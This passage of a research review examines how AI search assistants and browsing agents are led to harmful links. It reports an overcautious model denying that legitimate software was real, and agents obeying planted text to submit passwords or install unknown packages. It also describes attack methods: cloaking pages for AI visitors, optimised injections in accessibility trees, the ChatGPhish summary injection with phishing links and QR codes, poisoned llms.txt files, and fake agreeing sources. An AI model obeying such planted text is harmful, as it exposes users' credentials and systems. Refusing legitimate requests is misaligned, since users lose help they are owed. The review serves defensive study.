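| Harmful site cited without a warning (high risk) | 169 (24%) | 165 (24%) |
| Harmful site cited, with a warning or the official site identified (medium risk) | 68 (10%) | 42 (6%) |
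| Harmful site only in the list of sources (low risk) | 100 (14%) | 100 (14%) |
| No harmful site | 363 (52%) | 393 (56%) |

The study's main findings are that 47% of responses were risky (the keyword column adds up to 48%) and that 34% cited harmful content in the answer. The 34% figure better describes users' exposure, because few people open the list of sources. Even so, 68 of the 237 answers counted in that figure gave the user some help in spotting the problem.

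Everyday questions produced fewer high-risk answers than keywords did in ChatGPT Search (5 versus 12) and Perplexity Pro (18 versus 26), but more in Doubao (18 versus 10) and Kimi (40 versus 32). The researchers conclude that everyday questions are generally safer, although the total hardly changed.

In a third test, Luo and colleagues entered only a web address that the engine had returned earlier. Kimi gave a high-risk response for every address it could open, and most of the other engines usually did too. Someone who pastes a suspicious link into an assistant to check it may get a summary of the fraudster's claims.

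The researchers counted malware, scams, spam, piracy, gambling and adult sites as harmful along with phishing, and did not break the results down by type, so none of these percentages is a phishing rate. A link to pirated films would count as harmful even if the user had asked for one and was not misled about the address.

### Fake shops and links seen in use

Shopping questions also produce higher rates than Netcraft's login questions. In September 2026 Podqi, which sells anti-counterfeiting protection to brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and which regional sites they had. About 9% of the 6,795 responses contained a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account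 in Russian.

Podqi counted a response as risky if it named a shop posing as a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits or an abandoned domain, even if the assistant named the site only to warn against it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the risky responses recommended the site, 34% gave it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. The assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all responses.

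Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites most often, in 16% of responses. The assistants made up some of the regional shops. Asked about the clothing label Stüssy, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so a single round of testing goes out of date quickly. The drop could reflect better filtering, or some of the fake shops may have closed.

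ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) reports data closer to real use. The security company ESET examined 30 days of ChatGPT output data from ESET's worldwide monitoring and found links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages. The data probably came from customers' devices, since ESET sells a feature that checks links in AI responses and warns users about bad ones.

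ESET New Zealand says in a press release that ChatGPT "routinely" directs users to high-risk websites, but it gives no rate and does not say how many responses or links it examined. It counted addresses already on its blocklist, malicious scripts (including ones ChatGPT wrote), and links to potentially unwanted applications. A bad link can also appear in a response because the user pasted it in and asked whether it was safe. The data is good evidence that dangerous links reach ChatGPT users, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

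### Labels and brands

The same link could count as a failure in one study and pass in another:

| Link offered to a customer looking for a brand | Netcraft 2025 | Netcraft 2026 | Luo and colleagues | Podqi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live site posing as the brand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned domain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unrelated honest business | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gambling site | Yes | Not stated | Yes | No |

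The measured rates also depend on how testers decide which sites are malicious, and small labelling errors matter when malicious links are rare. A labelling method that wrongly flagged just 0.3% of safe links would produce about 62 false alarms among 20,706 links, more than the 58 malicious links in the June 2026 test. Netcraft does not explain how it labelled the links, although it has long experience of identifying phishing sites. Luo and colleagues had people check each link with the help of several detection services, and treated undecided links as safe. An automatic link detector they built later wrongly flagged about a third of the links in their test.

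Some malicious links were probably also misclassified as safe. A new phishing page has no bad reputation yet, and some attackers show harmless content to automated visitors and the phishing page to people. Luo and colleagues also left out sites where a criminal had taken over part of an otherwise harmless domain.

The rates also depend on which brands are tested. Podqi found risky links about half as often for well-known companies as for smaller ones. In 2025, Netcraft reported, without numbers, that results were also worse for regional banks and credit unions, and suggested that training data contains less about them. Its June 2026 test used some of the largest banks and retailers in the world, so customers of a small credit union may face a higher risk than 1.7%. But criminals have more reason to imitate a big bank, and no study has measured the net effect for login pages.

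Netcraft argues that AI answers are more dangerous than traditional search results, but it does not report testing an ordinary search engine on the same questions. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 1.7% is due to the AI and how much to phishing pages already in the search index.

### From a bad link to a loss, and back to its cause

The tests with prepared questions involved no customers, so they could not record who clicked or lost money. ESET New Zealand gives no such figures either. However, Luo and colleagues mention a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after running code from ChatGPT that connected to a fake service for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied code for a fake Solana service into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools, which suggests but does not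 prove that an assistant supplied the code.

It is also difficult to trace a bad link to its cause. Netcraft attributes its 2026 results to generative engine optimisation, citing Chen and colleagues' experiment with pages tailored to AI search, but Netcraft does not show that the fake Wells Fargo and Kohl's pages used those methods. The Wells Fargo page might have appeared in the answer because of its title, because of ordinary search ranking, or because Copilot happened to pick it that time. The question and answer would look the same in each case. To identify the cause, investigators would need to see the pages the search returned, repeat the question many times and then change one feature of the page at a time.

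In June 2026 Futurism reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found ChatGPT recommending fake shops for Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag brand. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that malicious content might have poisoned the model's training data. A live search that returned the fake shops could also explain the recommendation.

Luo and colleagues built two websites about an invented species, first an official site and then, about three weeks later, a phishing imitation. They labelled the imitation official in its title and keywords, and added a statement that the original could not be trusted. On Perplexity, all eight models they tried accepted the imitation as the authentic source and warned users about the original. An assistant can therefore accept a page's claims about itself when it has little other evidence. A bank with decades of news coverage and incoming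 links is better protected. Because the researchers changed the title, keywords and text together, it is unclear whether the metadata alone would have been enough.

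## Tests of metadata and other text that only machines read

Metadata can mislead a model only if the model receives it, and some products strip a page down to its main text before passing it to the model. Several people have tested whether assistants receive metadata, and their results conflict. Hardly anyone has tested whether assistants give metadata more weight than the text a visitor can see.

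### An address that existed only in the markup

In *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, Williams-Cook describes a web page he made for a fictional company selling duck T-shirts. The visible text gave no address, but he put a made-up one in a block of JSON-LD. JSON-LD normally uses a shared vocabulary, Schema.org, so that programs know what a field such as "streetAddress" means. Williams-Cook invented all his field names, so the block was correctly punctuated but meaningless as Schema.org data, and a program that followed the standard should have ignored it.

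He then gave ChatGPT and Perplexity a link to the page and asked for the company's address. Both repeated the fabricated address in full, and Perplexity's answer cited the page's structured data. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) publicized the test that February.

Williams-Cook thinks both systems read the block as ordinary text with odd punctuation. He concedes that the result does not prove they ignore valid structured data. A system that looked for valid fields first, found none and fell back on the raw code would have given the same answer. Either way, an attacker's markup does not have to be valid to reach the model.

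When Williams-Cook repeated the question later, the answer still contained the address, along with a note that the page was a test. Many people had written about the experiment by then, so their pages now turned up in the search. A new look-alike site would not get that kind of correction until somebody noticed it.

The search optimisation company searchVIU got the opposite result a few months earlier. For searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* (2025), its researchers published a page of invented products and put the eight prices in different parts of the code. In October 2025 they asked several assistants to list the products and prices. Three of the assistants fetched the page directly:

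| Where the price was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text (3 prices) | 3 found | 3 found | 0 found |
| Visible, but added by a script after loading (1 price) | 0 found | 1 found | 0 found |
| Structured data only (4 prices) | 0 found | 0 found | 0 found |

Perplexity and Google's AI Mode answered from stored copies of the page instead. Perplexity found one price and AI Mode found two, none of them from structured data. The sample was small, and searchVIU reports ten queries per assistant in one place and five in another.

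Claude scored zero throughout, but it missed even prices that any visitor could read, so its failure to report the hidden ones does not show that it discards structured data in particular. ChatGPT did not use searchVIU's JSON-LD in October but repeated Williams-Cook's a few months later. OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT converts pages to text. The questions also differed. Williams-Cook asked for one fact that appeared nowhere else, while searchVIU asked for a list that ChatGPT could partly fill from visible text. Neither tester could see what text the model had received, which would have settled the matter. Whether metadata reaches the model probably varies by product and over time.

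Metadata could also reach an assistant before anyone asks a question. Williams-Cook doubts that much of it survives in training data. The builders of FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, used a tool that extracts a page's main text and drops the scripts, including JSON-LD. The leading AI companies do not publish their methods, but they have the same reason to remove clutter. A search index is a more likely route. Google uses structured data to gather information about people and companies, and an answer engine could draw on that stored information without its model reading the page's code. searchVIU acknowledges that its test does not rule this out.

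### Whether structured data gets extra trust

Zscaler suggests, based on the two campaigns it studied, that some agents treat structured fields as stronger evidence. This may be true, but Zscaler did not test either page without the JSON-LD, so there is no direct evidence for it.

Search marketing offers mild evidence to the contrary. Williams-Cook cites a study by the SEO company Ahrefs of 1,885 web pages that had newly added JSON-LD. A comparison with 4,000 similar pages showed that adding it made essentially no difference to how often ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews cited a page. The consultant Gianluca Fiorelli objected that every page in the study already had at least 100 citations in AI Overviews. Structured data is supposed to help a machine identify something it doesn't recognise, and these sites were already well known. Look-alike domains are usually new and obscure, so the study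 is weak evidence about them. It also measured citations, and an assistant can cite a page without treating its publisher field as true.

Williams-Cook gives an example of an assistant ignoring structured information. Google's AI Overview stated that a car dealership was "not closed", while a panel on the same results page, drawn from Google's business database, marked it as permanently closed. This is a single case, and the database is not page metadata, but a system that prioritized structured records would not have made that mistake.

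A direct test would put one address in the visible text and a different one in the JSON-LD, then swap them, and repeat both versions many times. An assistant that trusted structured data would use the JSON-LD address each time. None of these testers ran such a test. searchVIU came closest by giving one product two conflicting prices, but both were hidden and no assistant found either.

Even that experiment would only partly answer the question for login pages, because a competent fraudster makes the visible text and the metadata agree.

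### Text read through the accessibility tree

An agent that uses the accessibility tree can receive text that a sighted user never notices. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility Tree*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked such an agent. The agent ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, inside Browser Gym, an open-source framework for browsing agents. At each step, the framework gave the model the user's goal, the page's accessibility tree and a list of possible actions.

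The researchers used an automated search to optimise text to trigger a chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement, and then added that text to the page. They did this for five real websites and tested each text on 200 user instructions. The lowest attack success rate was 83%. The attack failed more often when the user's instruction had only one obvious next step, such as clicking the logo to return to the homepage.

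Johnson and colleagues also tried to steal passwords. In this scenario, a malicious browser extension adds the text to a genuine login page, and the agent sends the user's login details to an outsider. They optimised a single text on eight login pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent gave away both the username and the password on three of the eleven (27%), and at least one of them on six (55%). With so few pages, the true rate for losing both could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 61%.

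The 83% figure comes from websites the researchers knew in advance, whereas the password attack had to work on unfamiliar pages. Both figures also depend on the model. Searching for optimised texts requires access to a model's internal workings, which open models such as Llama allow. The texts failed on two other open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, although earlier research suggests that attackers can optimise for several models at once.

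The browser extension makes the scenario somewhat artificial, since an extension that can rewrite login pages could probably record the password without an agent's help. But the attack took place on the real login page, so checking the domain would not have protected the agent.

Johnson and colleagues' agent read web pages through the accessibility tree, but they did not compare this with screenshots or raw HTML. Despite the study's title, their success rates apply to optimised text in general, not to accessibility labels as such. They also did not measure how often a plain false claim works, such as a fraudster labelling a button "Log in to Example Bank".

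### Pages served only to AI visitors

A website can also send AI assistants a different page from the one people see. This practice, called cloaking, is an old search spam trick. It is easy to use against AI assistants because many of them include their names in their page requests.

SPLX, which sells security for AI systems, demonstrated cloaking, or serving AI visitors a different page from the one people see, twice in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). The first demonstration used a portfolio site for a fictional designer. People saw an ordinary biography, while AI visitors received a profile describing her as a notorious saboteur. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the hostile version without flagging a problem.

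In the second demonstration, Atlas scored five fictional job candidates out of 100. Natalie Carter, whose site showed AI visitors an inflated résumé, came first with 88. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26. They supplied those résumés as downloaded files rather than web pages, which could have affected the scores. But the other four candidates scored the same both times, so the inflated résumé is the likely cause of the change.

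In both cases, SPLX used false statements rather than hidden instructions. These were enough because Atlas had no other information about the fictional people. SPLX does not report how many trials it ran, and it suggests but does not show that a site could deliver hidden instructions in the same way.

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), who works at the security software vendor JFrog, did test a request for action. He built an internal site with documentation for programmers. When the site detected an AI agent, it served a page that required a secret key stored on the user's computer before showing the documentation. He tried this on the coding tool Cursor with three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases but doesn't say how many there were.

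Much of his paper argues that malicious websites could pose a larger threat by recognising browsing agents and taking them over on a wide scale. Each step seems feasible, but he did not test this on the open web. Neither he nor SPLX tested a login page.

OpenAI gives users the common advice to open the cited source and check it. Cloaking weakens this advice because a user who opens a cloaked page sees different text from what the assistant read. A fraudster could show the assistant a reassuring page and the customer a fake login form.

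### Phishing links inside a summary

In *ChatGPhish* (May 2026), the security company Permiso described a way to place a phishing link inside ChatGPT's answer. Its researchers added instructions to a GitHub project page, opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then added a fake alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link the attacker had chosen. The same method worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted themselves.

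The user never asked where to log in, and ChatGPT did not label the link as coming from the page. An attacker who can add text to a page could put a phishing link there directly, so the attacker gains mainly from having ChatGPT present it. An account warning looks out of place in a software project's documentation, but in a ChatGPT answer it can look like a message from OpenAI.

Permiso also got ChatGPT to display images from URLs chosen by the attacker. The images loaded automatically and revealed the user's IP address and the time of the answer. In another version, the image was a QR code that took the user to the phishing page on a phone. A password manager on the user's computer cannot detect the wrong domain when the page opens on a phone.

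Permiso sells security products and gives no success rate. Its screenshots show that the attack worked at least several times in the spring of 2026. Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April, but OpenAI could not reproduce it from that report. When Permiso sent more detail on 1 May, OpenAI first classed the report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* inferred from this timeline that OpenAI had not yet fixed it.

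### Whether assistants read llms.txt

Assistants rarely fetch a site's llms.txt file, which is meant to tell language models which pages matter and so seems an obvious place for false login links. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, used traffic records from Ahrefs, her employer. About 38,000 of the 137,210 domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026.

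The remaining files received about 22,000 requests, mostly from search optimisation tools, general crawlers and other software unrelated to AI assistants. Bots that fetch pages to answer people's questions, such as ChatGPT's and Perplexity's, made about 790, or roughly one request a month for every 48 files. Agents and the services that support them made about 2,300, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was among the most frequent visitors. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file that did not exist, so AI bots apparently fetch one only when a link or instruction leads them to it.

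Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* found similar results across 6,455 sites that use the company's plug-in for creating these files. Even the AI bot with the highest request rate requested the file on only a small fraction of the sites it crawled. Common Crawl notes that no crawler is obliged to read the file.

Google's teams have been inconsistent about the file. Google told site owners that they did not need it for AI search, but days later the Chrome team added a check for it to a website auditing tool. John Mueller of Google then called the file a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools.

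The one measured failure also involved coding tools. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 of them, or about 2%, the llms.txt file or its longer version, llms-full.txt, pointed to a software package or domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that reported back when a computer ran them. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes.

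This shows that coding agents act on what they find in these files. It does not give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. The companies also wrote the files themselves, with no attacker involved. The weakness resembles the one with invented addresses, where a stranger can register a name that others already rely on. No measured attack is yet known in which a planted llms.txt file sent anyone to a false login page.

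### Honest text for AI readers

Many organisations write for AI readers without meaning to deceive anyone. According to Wix, Anthropic and Perplexity use llms.txt in their documentation, where it helps programmers' agents find the right page. Accessibility labels help blind people use a site. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material.

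Even serving a separate page to machines can be an ordinary business decision. A shop that sends an agent a plain list of its real prices is not misleading anyone, and the list may be easier for the agent to read than the shop's normal page. Conductor, a search marketing company, names Adobe's LLM Optimizer and a product from Scrunch as tools that help site owners serve separate pages to machines, but it disapproves of the practice and regards it as cloaking.

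A security filter therefore cannot treat text written for machines as a sign of fraud, because blocking every page that addresses AI systems would also block Anthropic's documentation.

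## Experiments with planted pages in AI search

A malicious page can affect an answer engine only if the search stage returns it and the model uses it. Researchers have mostly tested the two steps separately, using search spam or invented products rather than fake login pages. Reported success rates range from zero to over 70%, depending on the step, the model and the planted page's content.

### A thousand spam sites on nine answer engines

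Chen and colleagues, the Fudan University team that described the three-stage pipeline, tested it with spam already on the web. They entered 11,800 search terms into Google, some about illegal goods or content and the rest trending topics, and saved the top 50 results for each. Classifiers then picked out sites that used any of five established spam techniques, such as cloaking. The team took 200 examples of each technique to build SEO-Bench, a collection of 1,000 search terms, each paired with a spam site.

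They ran every search three times on nine answer engines, or 27,000 requests in all. ChatGPT and the five open-source systems used GPT-4o mini, and Gemini used version 1.5, both from 2024. An attack failed at the understanding stage if the system did not search at all, and at the retrieval stage if the spam site was missing from the results. It failed at the summarising stage if the system retrieved the site but left it out of the answer's references. Each percentage below is an average across systems and applies only to the attacks that reached that stage:

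| Stage | Blocked at this stage | Left from 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15.7% | 8,430 |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | 152 |
| Summarising | 85.2% | 22 |

The share that gets through is 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148, or about 0.22%, which gives the study's headline figure of 99.78% blocked.

Multiplying each system's own rates gives a success rate of about 1.6% for Komo (a small commercial engine), 0.6% for Perplexity, and zero for ChatGPT and four of the open-source systems. The retrieval average appears to count ChatGPT and Gemini as blocking everything, although the researchers could not see what either had retrieved. Leaving them out of that average lowers the overall figure only slightly, to about 99.7%.

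ChatGPT got a perfect score in large part because it did not search for 75.8% of the terms. In about seven out of ten of those cases, it had interpreted the term as a statement rather than a question. Asking where to log in to a bank would normally trigger a search, so this accidental protection would not help someone who asks that.

A larger problem is how the researchers chose the sample. Every site had already succeeded on Google for that exact search term, so the spammers' success rate on Google was guaranteed to be 100%, and almost any other system would look better. When the researchers entered the answer engines' reworded queries into Google, about 98% failed to bring up the spam site. Google would therefore have "blocked" nearly all the same attacks after a change of wording. A fair comparison would also need to test Google on spam that had succeeded on Perplexity.

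The 85.2% may also not apply to fake login pages, because SEO-Bench is not a sample of them. Chen and colleagues think the summarising stage dropped many spam pages because their content didn't fit the question, as when a copied news article contains an advertisement for something illegal. A phishing page copied from a bank's login page does fit a question about logging in, so the summarising stage may be less likely to drop it.

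Most of the answer engines favoured highly ranked domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This works against a newly registered look-alike domain, but it could help a phishing page on a trusted host, like the fake Wells Fargo page that Netcraft found on Google Sites.

### Websites built for AI search

Chen and colleagues also built 450 websites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product, and divided them into nine groups of 50. Seven groups used techniques meant to appeal to AI search. Some involved predicting the queries an assistant might generate, and others involved changing a page's layout, links, images or phrasing. The eighth group used a conventional spam technique, and the ninth was not manipulated. The researchers then asked each engine ten times to recommend a product.

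According to the abstract, two of the techniques "double the manipulation rate compared to the baseline". The published percentages are shares of all successful placements, not an attacker's chance of success. If one technique accounts for 20% of the placements and unaltered pages for 10%, there may have been 200 successes against 100, or two against one, and the shares would be the same even if nearly every attempt had failed.

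The Perplexity results may come from very few placements. Each technique's share of Perplexity's final citations is a multiple of one-eighth, which is consistent with a total of eight placements over the ten queries. The most successful technique's 37.5% would then be three placements. The paper reports only the shares, so the total could also be a larger multiple of eight.

The researchers told the engines to search only the test domain and recommend only sites from it. This kept the test pages out of other people's results, but also meant the pages had no honest competitors. The experiment can therefore indicate which of the 450 planted pages an engine prefers, but not how often a planted page would beat a real one. Comparing its results with the 0.22% from the first experiment cannot show that tailored pages are more dangerous than ordinary spam.

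GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 refused to open any of the test sites, perhaps because of stricter rules on fetching pages, so the results come only from Perplexity, Komo and the five open-source systems. Success varied among these systems. Open WebUI retrieved some of the sites but cited none of them in its answers, and on Perplexica one of the two "doubling" techniques did worse than no manipulation.

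### Complete metadata and ranking

Chen and colleagues also compared pages that the answer engines re-ranked above their Google positions with pages re-ranked below them. Complete metadata made no visible difference: on a scale from 0 to 1, average completeness was 0.4167 for the pages that rose and 0.4196 for those that fell, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.88). Image descriptions, which few sighted visitors read either, also made no visible difference.

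This is evidence against the idea that filling in every metadata field moves a page up. It is weak evidence about the effect of false metadata, because a title that falsely names Example Bank is just as complete as an accurate one. The comparison also covered only pages that both Google and the answer engine had already returned, so metadata could still have helped those pages get returned. Metadata can also affect an answer without moving the page up, as when ChatGPT and Perplexity repeated the made-up address in Williams-Cook's markup.

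### Invented cameras on Bing

A separate line of research studies the second step, getting a model to prefer a page it has already retrieved. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) introduced the term "preference manipulation attack" for text that biases a model's choice between competing sources. The text can be an indirect prompt injection or a persuasive claim with no instruction in it.

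The researchers published 50 pages about fictional products on their own domain and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. In one test, Copilot chose between a fictional camera and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended the fictional camera 34.0% of the time at first and 59.4% after they added hidden text to its page, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%). As in the Fudan experiment, the request named the test domain, so the researchers did not have to get their pages into ordinary search results.

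The researchers put attack text on a separate page to promote a fictional news site and suppress its rivals. On Copilot this worked up to 25% of the time, depending on the page's position in the results. In 80% of the successes, Copilot never mentioned the page that contained the text, so a user checking the cited sources would have found nothing wrong with them.

Nestaas and colleagues ran a small test that resembled a user asking about an official website. They added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. When they asked Copilot and Perplexity about the lab without naming a domain, both repeated the claim and often failed to cite the lab's main website, although it was the top search result. The researchers give no success rate, and the GitHub page already ranked well, which a new look-alike site usually would not.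 Still, the test suggests that an assistant can omit the official site even when the search has found it.

### Planted evidence in real search results

SearchGEO, a test from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), measures preference manipulation in newer models, using real competing pages. The researchers wrote 44 questions asking for a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. They stored real Google results for each question and replaced either the first result or the first three with planted ones promoting an invented brand. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended that brand, even if the model added a general warning.

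Each of the 13 models was tested on every question under six kinds of manipulation and once with clean results, for 308 cases per model. The attack success rates exclude the 44 clean cases and range from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0 of 264) to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash (83 of 264). Even if the trials were independent, 0 of 264 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

The kind of manipulation mattered at least as much as the model:

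| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the assistant | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden factual claim | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading search snippet, neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One source with false credentials | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A false authority and two pages citing it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

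Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4% is the average of its rates for six manipulations. The average is about 8% for the first three and about 55% for the last three. The overall figure therefore depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and that choice does not reflect how often criminals use each one.

The snippet test is the most relevant to metadata, because a search engine may take the snippet below a link from the page's description tag. When the snippet promoted the invented brand but the page did not mention it, the models almost never recommended the brand. Metadata that contradicts the page seems to be a weak attack. A copied login page does not have this contradiction, because its title, description and visible text all name the same bank.

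Gemini 3 Flash also accepted hidden claims more often than hidden instructions (eight of 44 trials versus one of 44), although the researchers hid both in the same parts of the page. They suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise commands in web pages but not false evidence. The experiment needs repeating because these counts are small and most of the other models resisted both.

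Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 39% of trials with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. One person had written all the sources, but they appeared to be independent of each other, and agreement between independent sources is normally a sensible reason to believe something. Repeating a single source had little effect, and the planted pages' position in the results made no significant difference.

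Chen, Ren and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt that told the model to check sources against each other and treat web content as potentially hostile. It reduced the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, helped DeepSeek and MiniMax but not Gemini. On Gemini, the attack success rate for the single source with false credentials rose from 27.3% to 59.1%.

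GPT-5.4 mini both wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, including its own, which is a possible weakness in the marking. Its judgments agreed with those of a model from a different company on a sample of answers, and rewriting some of the planted pages with that model barely changed the results for GPT-5.4 mini.

### From invented brands to real addresses

In SearchGEO, the real search results could include recommendations for other products but no evidence that the invented brand was fake. A search for a well-known bank would usually return its official site as well, which should make answers to login questions harder to manipulate.

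A smaller experiment shows how much the type of question can matter. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, with three planted sources promoting a fake one. GPT-5.4 mini, which had recommended an invented brand in just 2 of 264 cases in the main test, gave the exact command to install the fake add-on in all ten scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results were clean, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw, or a way to add such a function to it, was legitimate. Claude would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful attacks, even though an assistant this suspicious might refuse to give out a bank's real login address.

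SearchGEO also assumes that the planted pages have already reached the results. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) makes this criticism of research on generative engine optimisation in general: most tests keep the altered page in front of the model and never check whether a search would still find it. To estimate the risk to users, the two steps have to be combined:

P(bad recommendation) = P(page retrieved) × P(recommended, given that it was retrieved)

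Suppose, for illustration, that a fake page reached the results for 2% of questions and the model recommended it in 30% of those cases. Then 0.6% of answers would recommend it, so a model can fail often in an experiment while the product built on it rarely gives a bad link. Nobody has measured both rates for the same set of fake login pages. Netcraft's count of malicious links in real answers reflects both rates combined.

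### Paid networks of agreeing pages

Getting planted pages into the results for product recommendations is already a business. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a Chinese marketing service to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that posted them to trace the network behind the service, identifying 3,755 accounts on three content platforms. On Bilibili, the platform they studied most closely, the median account had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

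In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, questions that the network was targeting. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited web pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every cited page that names the network's client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu, had the highest share of pages written by network accounts, at 18%, while ChatGPT had none.

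The network often posts about one client from many accounts in the same week and copies articles between platforms within hours. An assistant could mistake this for the independent agreement that worked so well in SearchGEO. However, clients who bought more articles did not appear in more answers, so it is unclear how much the campaigns achieved.

Nearly all of the promotion was for ordinary consumer goods and services, and none of the questions asked for a login page. A bank has a known address that the assistant can look up, while many brands can plausibly be called the best road bike. The network is therefore better evidence that someone can buy a place among an assistant's sources than that a phisher could replace a bank's website in the assistant's answers.

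### Detecting manipulated text

If manipulated text looked different from honest text, a search engine could filter it out before the model read it. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *GEO-BENCH*, using 15 ways of rewriting or adding to a description to make a language model rank the item higher. They applied these to 729 items, mostly products, and asked a second model, Qwen2.5 14B from 2024, whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking system.

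The second model usually scored manipulated descriptions higher than originals, and did so in at least 70% of random pairings for every method that substantially improved an item's rank. When the researchers used these scores as a filter, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 6% of original descriptions, it caught all of the garbled text from two methods that optimised strings of characters by computer. It caught much less of the fluent text. The most effective method repeatedly queried the ranking model and kept what worked, and the filter caught 60% or 22% of its output, depending on which model wrote the text.

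A 6% false-positive rate also means that most warnings are false when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 pages were manipulated and the filter caught 60 of them, it would also flag 594 of the 9,900 honest pages, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be false. Adding a filter for promotional keywords caught more manipulated text but raised the share of originals flagged to 10%.

Nimase and colleagues also found that measured success depends heavily on the test. They scored one method's finished texts twice on the same ranking model, first with that method's evaluation program and then with their own. On a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The two programs used different prompts and product formats, and only the one by Nimase and colleagues averaged over different product orders. A fivefold difference between two published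 success rates may therefore come entirely from the evaluation programs, even when the attack and the model are the same.

Newer models also have trouble detecting subtle manipulation. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify pages optimised for AI search. Both caught 98.7% of the pages made with a preference manipulation method, but Gemini caught only 3.7% of the pages people had optimised by hand, and Claude 7.4%. A detector the researchers trained for the task performed much better. It flagged 8.9% of 10,095 real pages from Google and Gemini search results, though many of the flagged pages may belong to honest businesses that want AI assistants to cite them.

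Like the searches for injected instructions, such a detector could also miss an exact copy of a bank's login page.

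## Experiments on browsing agents and fake login pages

For a browsing agent to give the user's password to a fake login page, it has to accept the attacker's address, enter the login page and submit the data. The risk is therefore a product of three rates:

P(data lost) = P(address accepted) × P(login page entered, given acceptance) × P(data submitted, given entry)

Nobody has measured all three rates for the same agent and the same pages. Most experiments start with the agent already on the attacker's page, which in effect sets the acceptance rate to 100%. Even so, published submission rates range from 2% to 93%. Credential phishing succeeded against one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 6% of the time in one test and 83% in another.

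### Accepting a disguised address

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept malicious addresses disguised to look harmless. The researchers took real domains from public lists of malicious sites and disguised only the rest of the address. Some disguises inserted a famous company's domain, while others spelled out a recommendation of the site. The collection contains 61,845 of these addresses, covering ten everyday situations such as tracking a parcel or ordering food.

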